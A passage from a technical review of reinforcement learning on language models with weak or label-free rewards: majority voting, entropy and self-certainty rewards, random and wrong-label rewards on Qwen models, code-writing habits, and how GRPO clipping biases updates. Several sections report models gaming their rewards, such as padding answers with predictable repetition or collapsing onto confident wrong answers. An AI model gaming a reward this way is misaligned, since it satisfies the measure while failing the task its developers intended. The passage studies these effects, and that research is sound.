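The covariance from the previous section gives a better explanation. If the vote is right and a fraction $p$ of rollouts agree with it, the covariance between reward and correctness is $p(1-p)$. If the vote is wrong, the covariance is $-p_m p_r$, where $p_m$ is the share of rollouts giving the majority answer and $p_r$ is the share giving the right one. This is never positive, no matter how many individual rewards are correct, but it is close to zero when answers are scattered. It is −0.012 in the example with three matching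 rollouts, compared with +0.24 for a problem on which 60% of rollouts agree on the right answer. A few right votes can therefore outweigh many wrong ones. The main risk comes from problems on which most rollouts agree on the same wrong answer, as in the first example, where the covariance is −0.094.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same danger over several rounds. A popular wrong answer earns the reward, and its share of the vote grows each round. The paper proposes checking the votes with an outside tool.

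Choosing better answers accounts for only part of the improvement. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle level. A lack of mathematical ability is unlikely to explain a lower score on easier problems. After majority-vote training on the easiest level, the model scored 71.2% there, and its average response fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. Many of the original responses may have continued needlessly until they reached the 3,072-token limit.

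### Rewarding confidence

A reward can also ignore the final answer and use the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens as it writes. If the possible next tokens have probabilities $p_v$, the entropy at that position is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v.$$

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) used the negative of the average next-token entropy as the reward, so a rollout scores well if the model puts most of its probability on one token at each step. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, 0.33 when the split is 90% to 10%, and 0 when one token is certain. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao et al., 2025) rewarded "self-certainty", which measures how far the next-token distribution is from one that gives every token in the vocabulary equal probability.

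Agarwal and colleagues tested two forms of entropy, one averaged over tokens as above and one based on the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits them with the first study of entropy minimization in the later training of large language models, but describes their analysis as limited.

Prabhudesai and colleagues reported gains across model families and tests. Some of the largest gains came from Qwen2.5-Math models that initially scored at or near zero because they followed instructions badly. Zhao and colleagues reported that using self-certainty as the reward matched GRPO with correct answers in mathematics and sometimes beat it on other tasks, such as writing code.

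A later comparison is less favourable. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SpeCal*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters on the same difficult problems under each reward. The figures are averages over six mathematics tests:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.5% | 37.7% |
| Self-certainty | 36.6% | 38.0% |
| Low token entropy | 37.2% | 22.4% |
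| High sequence probability | 40.2% | 22.1% |
| Majority vote | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Stored answers | 46.7% | 51.1% |

Every reward improved the Qwen model's score. On the Llama-based model, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's solutions, both entropy rewards lowered the score by about 15 points and self-certainty barely changed it. Only majority voting worked nearly as well as the stored answers on both models.

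The entropy term that added 27 points in the one-problem experiment raised entropy, while these rewards lower it. If both can raise a Qwen model's score, neither more nor less entropy can be the whole explanation. Clipping also changes entropy, which matters for later explanations of the coin-flip result.

### Other model families

Shao and colleagues repeated both test-time training and one-example training on ten models. The gains mostly stayed within the Qwen family.

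The original experiments already showed signs of this. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Wang and colleagues' single problem raised its average across six tests from 17.5% to 19.0%, while training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it to 19.8%. The two results are close only because the full set added just 2.3 points. The same single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average by 17.8 points.

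The evidence on majority voting is more mixed. Zuo and colleagues report gains of 5 to 18 points on MATH-500 for six models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, compared with 37 to 40 points for the two Qwen2.5-Math models. A seventh model gained only 1.3 points, but it had started at 89.6%. All seven had been trained further after pretraining, which may partly explain why these results differ from Shao and colleagues'.

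A model's family and its previous training both seem to affect how long label-free training works. He and colleagues trained four models on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority votes instead of labels. The Llama 3.1 8B base model collapsed by step 40. A version with further training on example responses improved at first but collapsed later. Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200, and a distilled Qwen model with the same number of parameters was still stable at the end of the run.

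### How far label-free training goes

In their longest experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training with true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Then the scores fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, because the model's sampled answers agreed more and more often on wrong answers. The researchers tried five label-free rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the number of updates per batch, the drift penalty and the number of rollouts. Performance eventually degraded in nearly every setting. Even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

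The rewards failed in different ways. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, since each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Entropy rewards led to repetition, because a model can lower its average entropy by padding a response with text that is easy to predict.

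The researchers also trained the model on 25 MATH-500 problems one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, its most likely answer stayed right or wrong, and the model just became more confident. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Collapse depends strongly on the number of training problems. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the reward. They suggest that a small set makes the model more confident on those particular problems without changing its general behaviour much. As evidence, they report that the model drifted about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. Test-time training uses a few dozen or a few hundred questions, which would explain why it looked so reliable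 in 2025.

In a more extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong and more than 40% of responses agreed with it. After 100 steps, none of the voted labels was right, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose. The model can't have learned correct answers from those labels, so it must have learned something else that helped on other problems. In their earlier experiment, training on any of six problems with mostly wrong labels also led the model to solve two unseen problems it had previously got wrong. But its answers to the same two problems had also become correct in the single-problem runs, so it was probably close to solving them anyway.

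The time until collapse also predicts how well a model will respond to true answers. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the point at which fewer than 1% of the vote-based rewards agree with the true ones. Agreement can fall this low because a model that gives the same wrong answer on every rollout earns a wrong reward each time. For seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, the step ranged from 14 to 195 in the quickest version of the test, and models that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary RLVR. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs. He and colleagues also say that the test needs no true answers, which seems wrong because measuring the collapse step requires them, even though the training doesn't.

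### Adding a few true labels

If wrong votes cause the collapse, removing them should prevent it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Self-Belief Misleads* by leaving out every problem whose vote was wrong, and training became stable. Identifying the wrong votes requires knowing the answers, so they looked for the best way to use a limited number of true labels.

Their method, CARE, uses two small classifiers that take data from a problem's rollouts, including their lengths, how the answers cluster, and the model's internal activations. The first estimates whether the vote is right, and CARE keeps the votes that look most reliable. For the rest, the second estimates how much the advantages would change if the true answer replaced the vote. CARE gets true labels for the problems where the expected change is largest and discards the others. In the example with six votes for A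 and four for B, the change is zero if A is right and large if B is right.

The table shows averages over six mathematics tests for Qwen3 base models of three sizes:

| Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true labels chosen at random, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE with 20% true labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
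| All true labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Replacing a random fifth of the votes with true answers barely helped, because most of the wrong votes remained. When Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the model on only those randomly chosen true labels, without the votes, it did better than with both. Discarding votes may therefore matter as much to CARE as obtaining true labels.

Other methods weight the votes without any labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts training to how reliable the vote on each prompt is likely to be. Tang and colleagues instead use the model's internal activations to give more weight to groups of rollouts that differ from one another in a moderately organized way, and to rollouts that resemble the rest of their group. Their method raised the majority-vote average from 42.7% to 45.6% on the Qwen model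 and from 47.9% to 50.3% on the Llama-based one, within about a point of training with all true answers.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMin*, combined the two ideas on the same Qwen model. The two papers share several authors and baseline figures, so they aren't independent evidence. GeoMin first trains on a small labelled set and learns how the activations of right and wrong rollouts differ. It then uses that difference to choose which votes on unlabelled problems to accept. About 89% of the votes it accepted were right, and it accepted about 89% of all the right votes.

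GeoMin averaged 44.2% with true labels for 1% of the problems, 46.9% with 5% and 47.9% with 10%. Ordinary training with every label averaged 46.7%, about the same as GeoMin with 5%. Adding the same 10% of labels to plain majority voting gave only 43.2%, half a point more than voting alone.

Most of GeoMin's advantage seems to come from the labelled problems. When Zhu and colleagues left out the second stage, and so all the unlabelled problems, the average fell by only 1.7 points, to about 46.2%. Training on a tenth of the labels alone therefore scored three points higher than training on the same labels mixed with unfiltered votes.

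## Experiments with random, format-only and wrong-answer rewards

The one-example and majority-vote results led Shao and colleagues to ask how little information a reward can carry and still improve a model. They kept the training procedure fixed and replaced the ground-truth reward with progressively worse ones, down to random rewards and rewards for matching labels they believed to be wrong. They revised the study in February 2026, and it later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

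### Five rewards on one model

In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trains for 300 steps on the DeepScaleR problem set. One run takes about a day on eight A100 chips. The model scores 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu challenge that score by comparing it with official and standardized evaluations.

| Reward | MATH-500 after training | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
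|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | +29.1 points | +15.3 points |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 points | – |
| Incorrect label | 73.5% | +24.1 points | +10.2 points |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 points | +10.2 points |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 points | +10.3 points |

With 500 questions, sampling error is about two points, too small to explain any of the MATH-500 gains. The ranking of the spurious rewards is less secure, because it depends on when training stops. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, had announced the result two weeks earlier in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, with gains of 19.8 points for the format reward and 15.8 for the random reward. The paper's runs show the same order at step 150, with 71.4% for format and 65.0% for random. By step 300, the random reward was ahead, and the format-trained model seems to have lost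 about eight points.

Most of the improvement came within the first 50 steps, except with the random reward, which took longer. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 steps to benefit from the random reward, and it gained only 4.9 points on AMC.

Shao and colleagues also tested random rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and each eventually raised the MATH-500 score by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, a group of 16 rollouts contains a reward only 1.6% of the time, so on average only one of the 64 prompts in a step contributes to the update. In that prompt's group, the rewarded rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each. A probability of 0 left the model unchanged, as expected from the advantage formula.

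### Newer questions and other models

The gains from spurious rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, the only one of these tests too recent to be in the models' training data. Ground-truth rewards still did clearly better there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, and Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about two points may mean nothing. They suspect the gains shrank because the 2025 questions are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* instead attributes this to contamination of the older tests.

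They then repeated the experiment on eight more models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one, which gave less consistent results. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% on MATH-500 and gained 15.5 points with the ground-truth reward, but its score stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and improved only with informative rewards, while some of the other rewards lowered its score.

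The instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, barely improved with any reward, including ground truth. Shao and colleagues think the earlier training had already brought out whatever these rewards could bring out.

These results weaken the evidence for any new reward tested only on Qwen. A 20-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is not evidence that a reward is informative if a random reward does as well. In their ICML summary, Shao and colleagues recommend testing on several model families and including spurious rewards as controls.

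### Python that no computer runs

To explain why the Qwen2.5-Math family responded to almost any reward, Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that it had before RLVR and the other models lacked. They found that 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. They call this behavior "code reasoning".

For example, when asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model writes a short program and then writes 10.816653826391969 as its output. This matches √117 to 14 decimal places, although the model generated it one token at a time, like the rest of the text. The model then simplifies √117 to 3√13. The predicted output can also be wrong. When asked to convert 999 to base six, the model writes a suitable program but gives the output as 4323 instead of 4343.

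The model still wrote code when 999 was changed to 1000, 998 or 100, but it solved the problem in prose when the problem was retold as a story about 999 objects and a number system with the digits 0 to 5. Shao and colleagues infer that the pretraining data included many similar questions with code in their solutions, and that whether the model writes code depends more on a question's wording than on its mathematics. Lambert suggests in Interconnects that Qwen's developers may have used synthetic solutions to questions that matched the test questions except for their numbers. Nobody outside Alibaba can check this without the training data.

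Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time. For answers without code, Shao and colleagues give both 28.0% and 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score (0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4). The 35.0% is probably a mistake, because it is also the share of answers without code.

The next table compares the habit across models. The last column gives the change in MATH-500 score when the experimenters made each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

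| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when forced to start with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | – | 3.0% | +10.0 points |
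| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | −1.2 points |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 points |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −28.6 points |

Only the two Qwen2.5-Math models both use code and do better with it. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT (OLMo2-7B after further training on example responses) write code almost all the time and are less accurate when they do.

The accuracy columns alone can't show that code helps, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B chooses when to write code and might choose it for easier questions. Shao and colleagues therefore tracked individual questions through training and intervened directly on the model's use of code.

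### Which answers improved

With every reward except the coin flip, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code climbed to about 90% within 15 steps. With the coin-flip reward, the share rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. With the ground-truth reward, code use later fell as the model's prose solutions became more accurate. Shao and colleagues interpreted this fall as a sign that the model was learning more from the correct reward than the habit of writing code.

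They also sorted the 500 test questions by whether the model used prose or code before training and after 150 steps. Converting their percentages into numbers of questions gives the following:

| Reward | Answers with code at step 150 | Net gain in questions solved | Gain where prose became code | Gain on all other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 47% | 144 | 36 | 108 |
| Majority vote | 72% | 135 | 68 | 67 |
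| Incorrect label | 86% | 121 | 71 | 50 |
| Format | 93% | 110 | 83 | 27 |
| Random | 82% | 78 | 64 | 14 |

Shao and colleagues report that switching from prose to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain on average, ranging from 25% with the ground-truth reward to 82% with the random reward. The five rewards produced similar-looking scores in rather different ways. They differed mostly in the gains that did not come from switching to code, which were 108 questions with the ground-truth reward and 14 with the random reward.

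In the coin-flip run, code answers were right 62% of the time after training, practically the same as before, but the number of wrong prose answers fell from 126 to 18. Some of the original prose answers may have failed because they never reached a conclusion. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama and OLMo models do, and that answers with code often avoid this repetition. They tried giving a reward of 1 to any response in which no string occurs more than ten times, whatever its answer. This raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC but did little for the other models, and lowered the scores of some. So code is probably only one of several habits that training can strengthen in Qwen2.5-Math, and it may help partly by getting the model to finish its answers.

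### Encouraging and suppressing code

The forced opening sentence is the simplest test of cause. Without any training, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.0 points, about 70% of the gain from 300 steps of training with coin-flip rewards. The resulting 64.4% is close to the 60.9% that the model already achieved when it chose code, which suggests that using it for easier questions explains little of the accuracy difference between answers with and without code.

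The sentence does more than change the share of answers with code. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers without it. Even if the sentence had made every correct prose answer wrong, the score would have dropped by less than five points, but it dropped by 19.4. The sentence must also have made the model's code answers worse, so the column doesn't isolate how much writing code helps each model.

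Shao and colleagues next rewarded any response that contained the word "python", whether or not the answer was correct. After 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced sentence, while other models gained little.

This reward ignores mathematics, but it can still mildly favor correct answers in one model and wrong answers in another. The figures above imply that about 80% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct answers contained code, compared with 50% of its wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the shares were 88% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones. These shares cover the whole test, while GRPO compares answers to a single question, where the relation could be weaker.

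The opposite intervention withheld the reward from any response that contained "python". Shao and colleagues report it for three of the original rewards:

- With the format reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving.
- With incorrect labels, it improved as much as before on MATH-500 and somewhat less on AMC and AIME.
- With ground truth, it still improved.

The format result is consistent with the format reward working by increasing code use, but it isn't conclusive. A penalty on code also trains the model to stop using its more accurate method, so worse reasoning could cancel out any gain from better formatting. The incorrect-label result is harder to explain by code use alone, because the model gained just as much on MATH-500 when responses containing code received no reward. Shao and colleagues suggest that other changes, such as less repetition, compensated.

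Rewarding only responses without code helped models that do worse when they use code. OLMo2-7B-SFT lost accuracy under the plain format and incorrect-label rewards, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when responses also had to contain no code to earn them.

A similar test of the random reward would be difficult to interpret. If the coin flip applied only to prose answers and code always received zero, the reward would no longer be purely random, because prose would receive ½ on average. The evidence that code causes the improvement under pure coin flips is therefore indirect. Code use and accuracy rise together, and other ways of increasing code use also raise accuracy.

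### When weak rewards are enough

Only a few models have a habit of writing Python. In *Mirage or Method?* (August 2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues looked for a more general condition. They proposed that weak rewards work when the model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k. They call this model-task alignment, a term unrelated to the model's values. A model that almost never succeeds needs a reward that identifies its rare successes.

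To test this on more than mathematics, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DAPO for 300 steps, using DeepScaleR's problems for mathematics and easy SynLogic puzzles for logic. They tested logic on SynLogic's 35 kinds of generated puzzle, the general reasoning collections BBH and BBEH, and KOR-Bench, whose problems depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. They judged Qwen strong in mathematics and Llama weak, based on pass@k. Both models were strong in KOR-Bench's Operation and Counterfactual categories and weak on the rest of the logic tests.

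| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Llama, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 32.5% | 27.2% | 60.4% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ground truth | +30.2 | +6.1 | +55.2 | +15.6 | +41.1 | +20.2 |
| Majority vote | +28.6 | +5.2 | +29.2 | +6.8 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| Random | +16.7 | −5.7 | +26.4 | +8.8 | +8.7 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect label | +16.2 | −6.1 | +33.6 | +9.6 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
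| Format | +14.5 | −1.0 | +10.0 | +8.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The most important results are in the Operation columns, where Llama, which had seemed immune to spurious rewards, gained 8 to 10 points from each of the three. Neither model could complete truncated Operation questions word for word, so Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards can work without contamination. On SynLogic, where both models started near zero, ground-truth rewards added 41 and 20 points, while majority voting added almost nothing.

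Code doesn't explain these gains either. Llama used no code on Operation before or after training with the random reward. Qwen2.5-7B's use of code on MATH-500 rose from 89% to 94% with random rewards and to 97% with format rewards. Shao and colleagues found that this model is less accurate when it uses code, so these increases would be expected to lower its scores, but the scores rose by 17 and 15 points respectively.

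Wu and colleagues found a similar division with other kinds of limited feedback. Training on a single mathematics problem took Qwen to between 59% and 65% on MATH-500, but training on a single logic puzzle changed its SynLogic score by no more than a point. They also tried updating only on wrong answers, which makes those answers less likely without reinforcing right ones. Qwen then reached 68.7% on MATH-500, compared with 71.0% for normal training. It made no progress on SynLogic, where updating only on right answers took it to 24.8%. When correct answers are rare, making wrong ones less likely mostly moves probability to other wrong ones, so training needs a reward that identifies the correct attempts.

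Model-task alignment is still a rather loose rule for predicting results. Wu and colleagues don't give a pass@k value that separates strong from weak alignment. Before training, Qwen scored higher on BBH (45.2%) than on MATH-500 (40.8%), but they class BBH as weak, and the random reward lowered the score there by 12.5 points. Incorrect labels lowered Qwen's score by 4.4 points on Counterfactual, which they class as strong, and the random reward raised its score by 8.7 points on SynLogic, which they class as weak. The table also gives only one figure per combination, with no measure of variation between runs, which matters a lot for random rewards.

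### The same coin flips on different checkpoints

Comparing Qwen with Llama changes the architecture, the data and the developer at once. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-2-1124-7B, saved at different points in its original training. The checkpoints were tested on newly generated arithmetic problems, which can't have leaked into the training data.

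For checkpoints from early in pretraining, even ground-truth rewards improved scores little. For later checkpoints, ground-truth rewards were effective but random rewards remained weak. Random rewards produced large gains only once the model entered mid-training, a final stage of pretraining on selected, more task-focused text. A checkpoint's score before reinforcement learning poorly predicted how much it could improve. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with ground-truth rewards.

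In their most controlled experiment, Mao and colleagues took the checkpoint from the end of general pretraining and one from just after the start of mid-training. They saved rollouts from each, assigned coin-flip rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same rollouts and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and rollout set.

| Source of rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
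|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of rollouts. Both checkpoints learned from the same text and rewards, so the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves. This supports Shao and colleagues' view that pretraining determines what a spurious reward can bring out.

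The best scores should be read with caution. The run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5-point average gain in its row. The other 15 runs gained almost nothing on average. Random updates sometimes greatly improve a model, but identifying the improved run requires the true answers. This may also be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit from random rewards in OLMo2-7B, although they also used a different test.

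Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs with random rewards rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, every score they recorded stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training prompts contained no questions, so there were no right answers to learn. The successful runs must therefore have strengthened some general way of responding to a request for mathematics.

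### What a box or a wrong label can teach

An ability the model already has explains what improves, but the update must still favour that ability. Most of the spurious rewards can make it do so. By the covariance formula, a reward strengthens any feature that is more common in the responses it rewards, including features that nobody meant to reward.

Before training, about a fifth of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 had no final answer that the scoring program could read, so the format reward, which is given for a boxed answer, had many failures to correct. A response that repeats itself until it runs out of tokens never gives a boxed answer. If responses that use code repeat themselves this way less often, they also earn the reward more often, which would explain why rewarding boxed answers increases the use of Python.

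Incorrect labels are more puzzling, because they penalize the right answer. Shao and colleagues offer two explanations. Many wrong labels are close to the correct answer, so a response that matches one may contain mostly sound reasoning. And a response can match a label only if it contains an answer that the verifier can extract, so the reward also works as a format reward.

The base-six problem shows how both could happen. Suppose the label is the near-miss 4323. Of eight rollouts, three give 4323, one gives the correct 4343, and four never finish. The three matching rollouts get an advantage of +1.29 each and the other five get −0.77 each, so the only correct answer is penalized as much as the unfinished ones. But the four rollouts that used the right method and finished have a combined advantage of +3.10, and the four unfinished ones have −3.10. On this problem the model learns a wrong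 digit, but it may also learn to divide repeatedly by six and state a result, which helps on other problems.

Shao and colleagues didn't test either explanation separately. Another group got a different result in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Their model trained on entirely wrong labels did about as well as its base model on MATH-500 with one attempt, and worse with more. Training with a format-only reward consistently worked better than training on the wrong labels. Shao and colleagues had found the opposite, with incorrect labels beating the format reward by ten points, but some of the labels Shao and colleagues treated as incorrect may have been right.

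The explanations above don't account for the effect of random rewards. A random reward has no covariance with finishing a response, boxing an answer or writing Python, so it can't reinforce any of them on average, however useful they are. In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping was the cause, because random rewards gave no reliable improvement without it, but they left the exact mechanism to future work. Their revised abstract presents clipping as the explanation. Chen and colleagues dispute this, and *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, still treats the question as open.

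## How clipping could turn a random reward into a learning signal

Without clipping, the expected update from a coin-flip reward is exactly zero, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with this reward. Either some part of the training procedure pushes the model in a consistent direction whatever the reward, or the model drifted by chance in a direction that helped. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping causes a consistent push.

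The researchers arrived at clipping by elimination. Lambert explains in Interconnects that the random reward is the only one in the study whose advantages don't depend on what the model writes. That left the other main quantity in GRPO's formula, the probability ratio, which clipping acts on.

### The average of a clipped update

Shao and colleagues define the clipping bias as the expected gradient with clipping minus the expected gradient without it. With a random reward, the expected gradient without clipping is zero, so the clipping bias is the whole expected update.

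A token with probability ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$ contributes $\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho)A)$ to the quantity that training increases, where $\mathrm{clip}(\rho)$ limits $\rho$ to the range 0.8 to 1.2.

If $A$ is positive, the contribution equals $A\cdot\min(\rho,\mathrm{clip}(\rho))$. When $\rho$ is below 1.2, this is $\rho A$, with gradient $A\nabla\rho$, so the update raises the token's probability. When $\rho$ is above 1.2, the contribution is constant at $1.2A$, so the gradient is zero.

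If $A$ is negative, factoring it out of the minimum turns the minimum into a maximum, so the contribution is $A\cdot\max(\rho,\mathrm{clip}(\rho))$. When the ratio is above 0.8, this is again $\rho A$, and the update lowers the probability. Below 0.8, the contribution is constant, so the gradient is zero.

A coin flip determines which case applies. Let $\mu$ be the probability that the advantage is positive times its average size when it is positive. Advantages average to zero, so the negative ones contribute $-\mu$ to the average.

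| Probability ratio | From positive advantages | From negative advantages | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | $+\mu\nabla\rho$ | 0 | $+\mu\nabla\rho$ (up) |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | $+\mu\nabla\rho$ | $-\mu\nabla\rho$ | 0 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | $-\mu\nabla\rho$ | $-\mu\nabla\rho$ (down) |

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote it, and earlier updates on the same batch have raised it to 0.65, a ratio of 1.3. If the coin rewards the rollout, clipping cancels the upward push. If the coin doesn't, the downward push goes ahead in full. Over many flips the token therefore moves down, toward the edge of its range at 0.60. A token that has dropped from 0.50 to 0.35 moves up toward 0.40 for the same reason. (One inequality in the paper's combined formula points the wrong way, but the final result is right.)

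*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) separately derives the same result: the average gradient is zero inside the range and points back toward the range outside it. It also includes the caveat that results about gradients at a fixed policy don't determine how the parameters change over a training run.

The cancellation in the middle row depends on the advantage being independent of the ratio. This assumption is reasonable in Shao and colleagues' setup because they use each rollout for only one update, so a token's ratio has changed because of other rollouts' rewards. If they used each rollout for several updates, tokens from rewarded rollouts would tend to have higher ratios because of their own earlier rewards, and the two columns would no longer cancel.

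The size of the bias also depends on the reward probability. With a probability of 0.5 and 16 rollouts per group, $\mu$ is about 0.48. With a probability of 0.001, it is about 0.001 × 3.87 ≈ 0.004, over 100 times smaller, yet that run also eventually gained 15 to 20 points. AdamW, the optimizer that most GRPO training uses, partly compensates for small gradients by rescaling them, but the result is still hard to explain by the average update alone.

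### From a brake to a bias

As described so far, clipping only opposes large changes in either direction. The changes are measured from the model that generated the current batch, so the reference point moves with every new batch. If clipping worked equally well in both directions, it wouldn't make any behavior more common.

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping affects common and rare tokens differently because its limits are proportional to a token's old probability. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can never push it down and can only push it up if it falls below 0.68. A token at 0.02 has a range of 0.016 to 0.024, so a rise of just over 0.4 percentage points is enough to produce a downward push. Chen and colleagues restate the argument as a cap on gains. While the upper limit holds, a token can gain at most 0.2 times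 its old probability, which is 0.004 for the rare token and 0.17 for the common one, more than the 0.15 it has left to gain. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping gradually concentrates probability on what the model already tends to write.

The two examples aren't enough to support this conclusion. The upper limit is unreachable only for tokens with a starting probability above 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83, and every other token has limits on both sides. A narrow range doesn't by itself imply a downward bias, because clipping pushes the token at 0.02 up when its probability falls below 0.016 and down when it rises above 0.024. The token at 0.85 isn't free to rise either, because its alternatives become less likely as it becomes more likely, and clipping pushes them back up once they fall below their own lower limits.

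A model with only two possible tokens shows what remains of the argument. Suppose the tokens have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. The rarer token's range is 0.12 to 0.18, so clipping starts to favor the common token when the split reaches 82/18 and the rare one when it reaches 88/12. Both are three percentage points away. But a gradient update changes the model's log-odds, not its probabilities directly, and with a fair coin it is equally likely to move them up or down by a given amount. Measured in log-odds, the two limits aren't equally far away:

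| Old split | Clipping favors the common token from | Change in log-odds | Clipping favors the rare token from | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | – | 0.41 | – | 0.41 |
| 65/35 | 58/42 | 0.30 | 72/28 | 0.33 |
| 85/15 | 82/18 | 0.22 | 88/12 | 0.26 |
| 98/2 | 97.6/2.4 | 0.19 | 98.4/1.6 | 0.23 |

From an 85/15 split, a random change of 0.24 triggers clipping if it favors the rare token but not if it favors the common one. On average, clipping therefore favors the common token, even when the upper limit is reachable. The asymmetry is rather small, though, and it disappears when the tokens are equally likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers. If a single token decided whether it did so, the second row would apply, where the two distances differ by only about a tenth.

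### What each limit does to entropy

If clipping concentrates probability on common tokens, policy entropy should fall under random rewards. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the upper and lower clipping limits separately in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that, in a simplified model with a separate parameter for every token in every context, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. In the two-token example, the upper limit holds down a rare token that has risen, and the lower limit holds up a rare token that has fallen.

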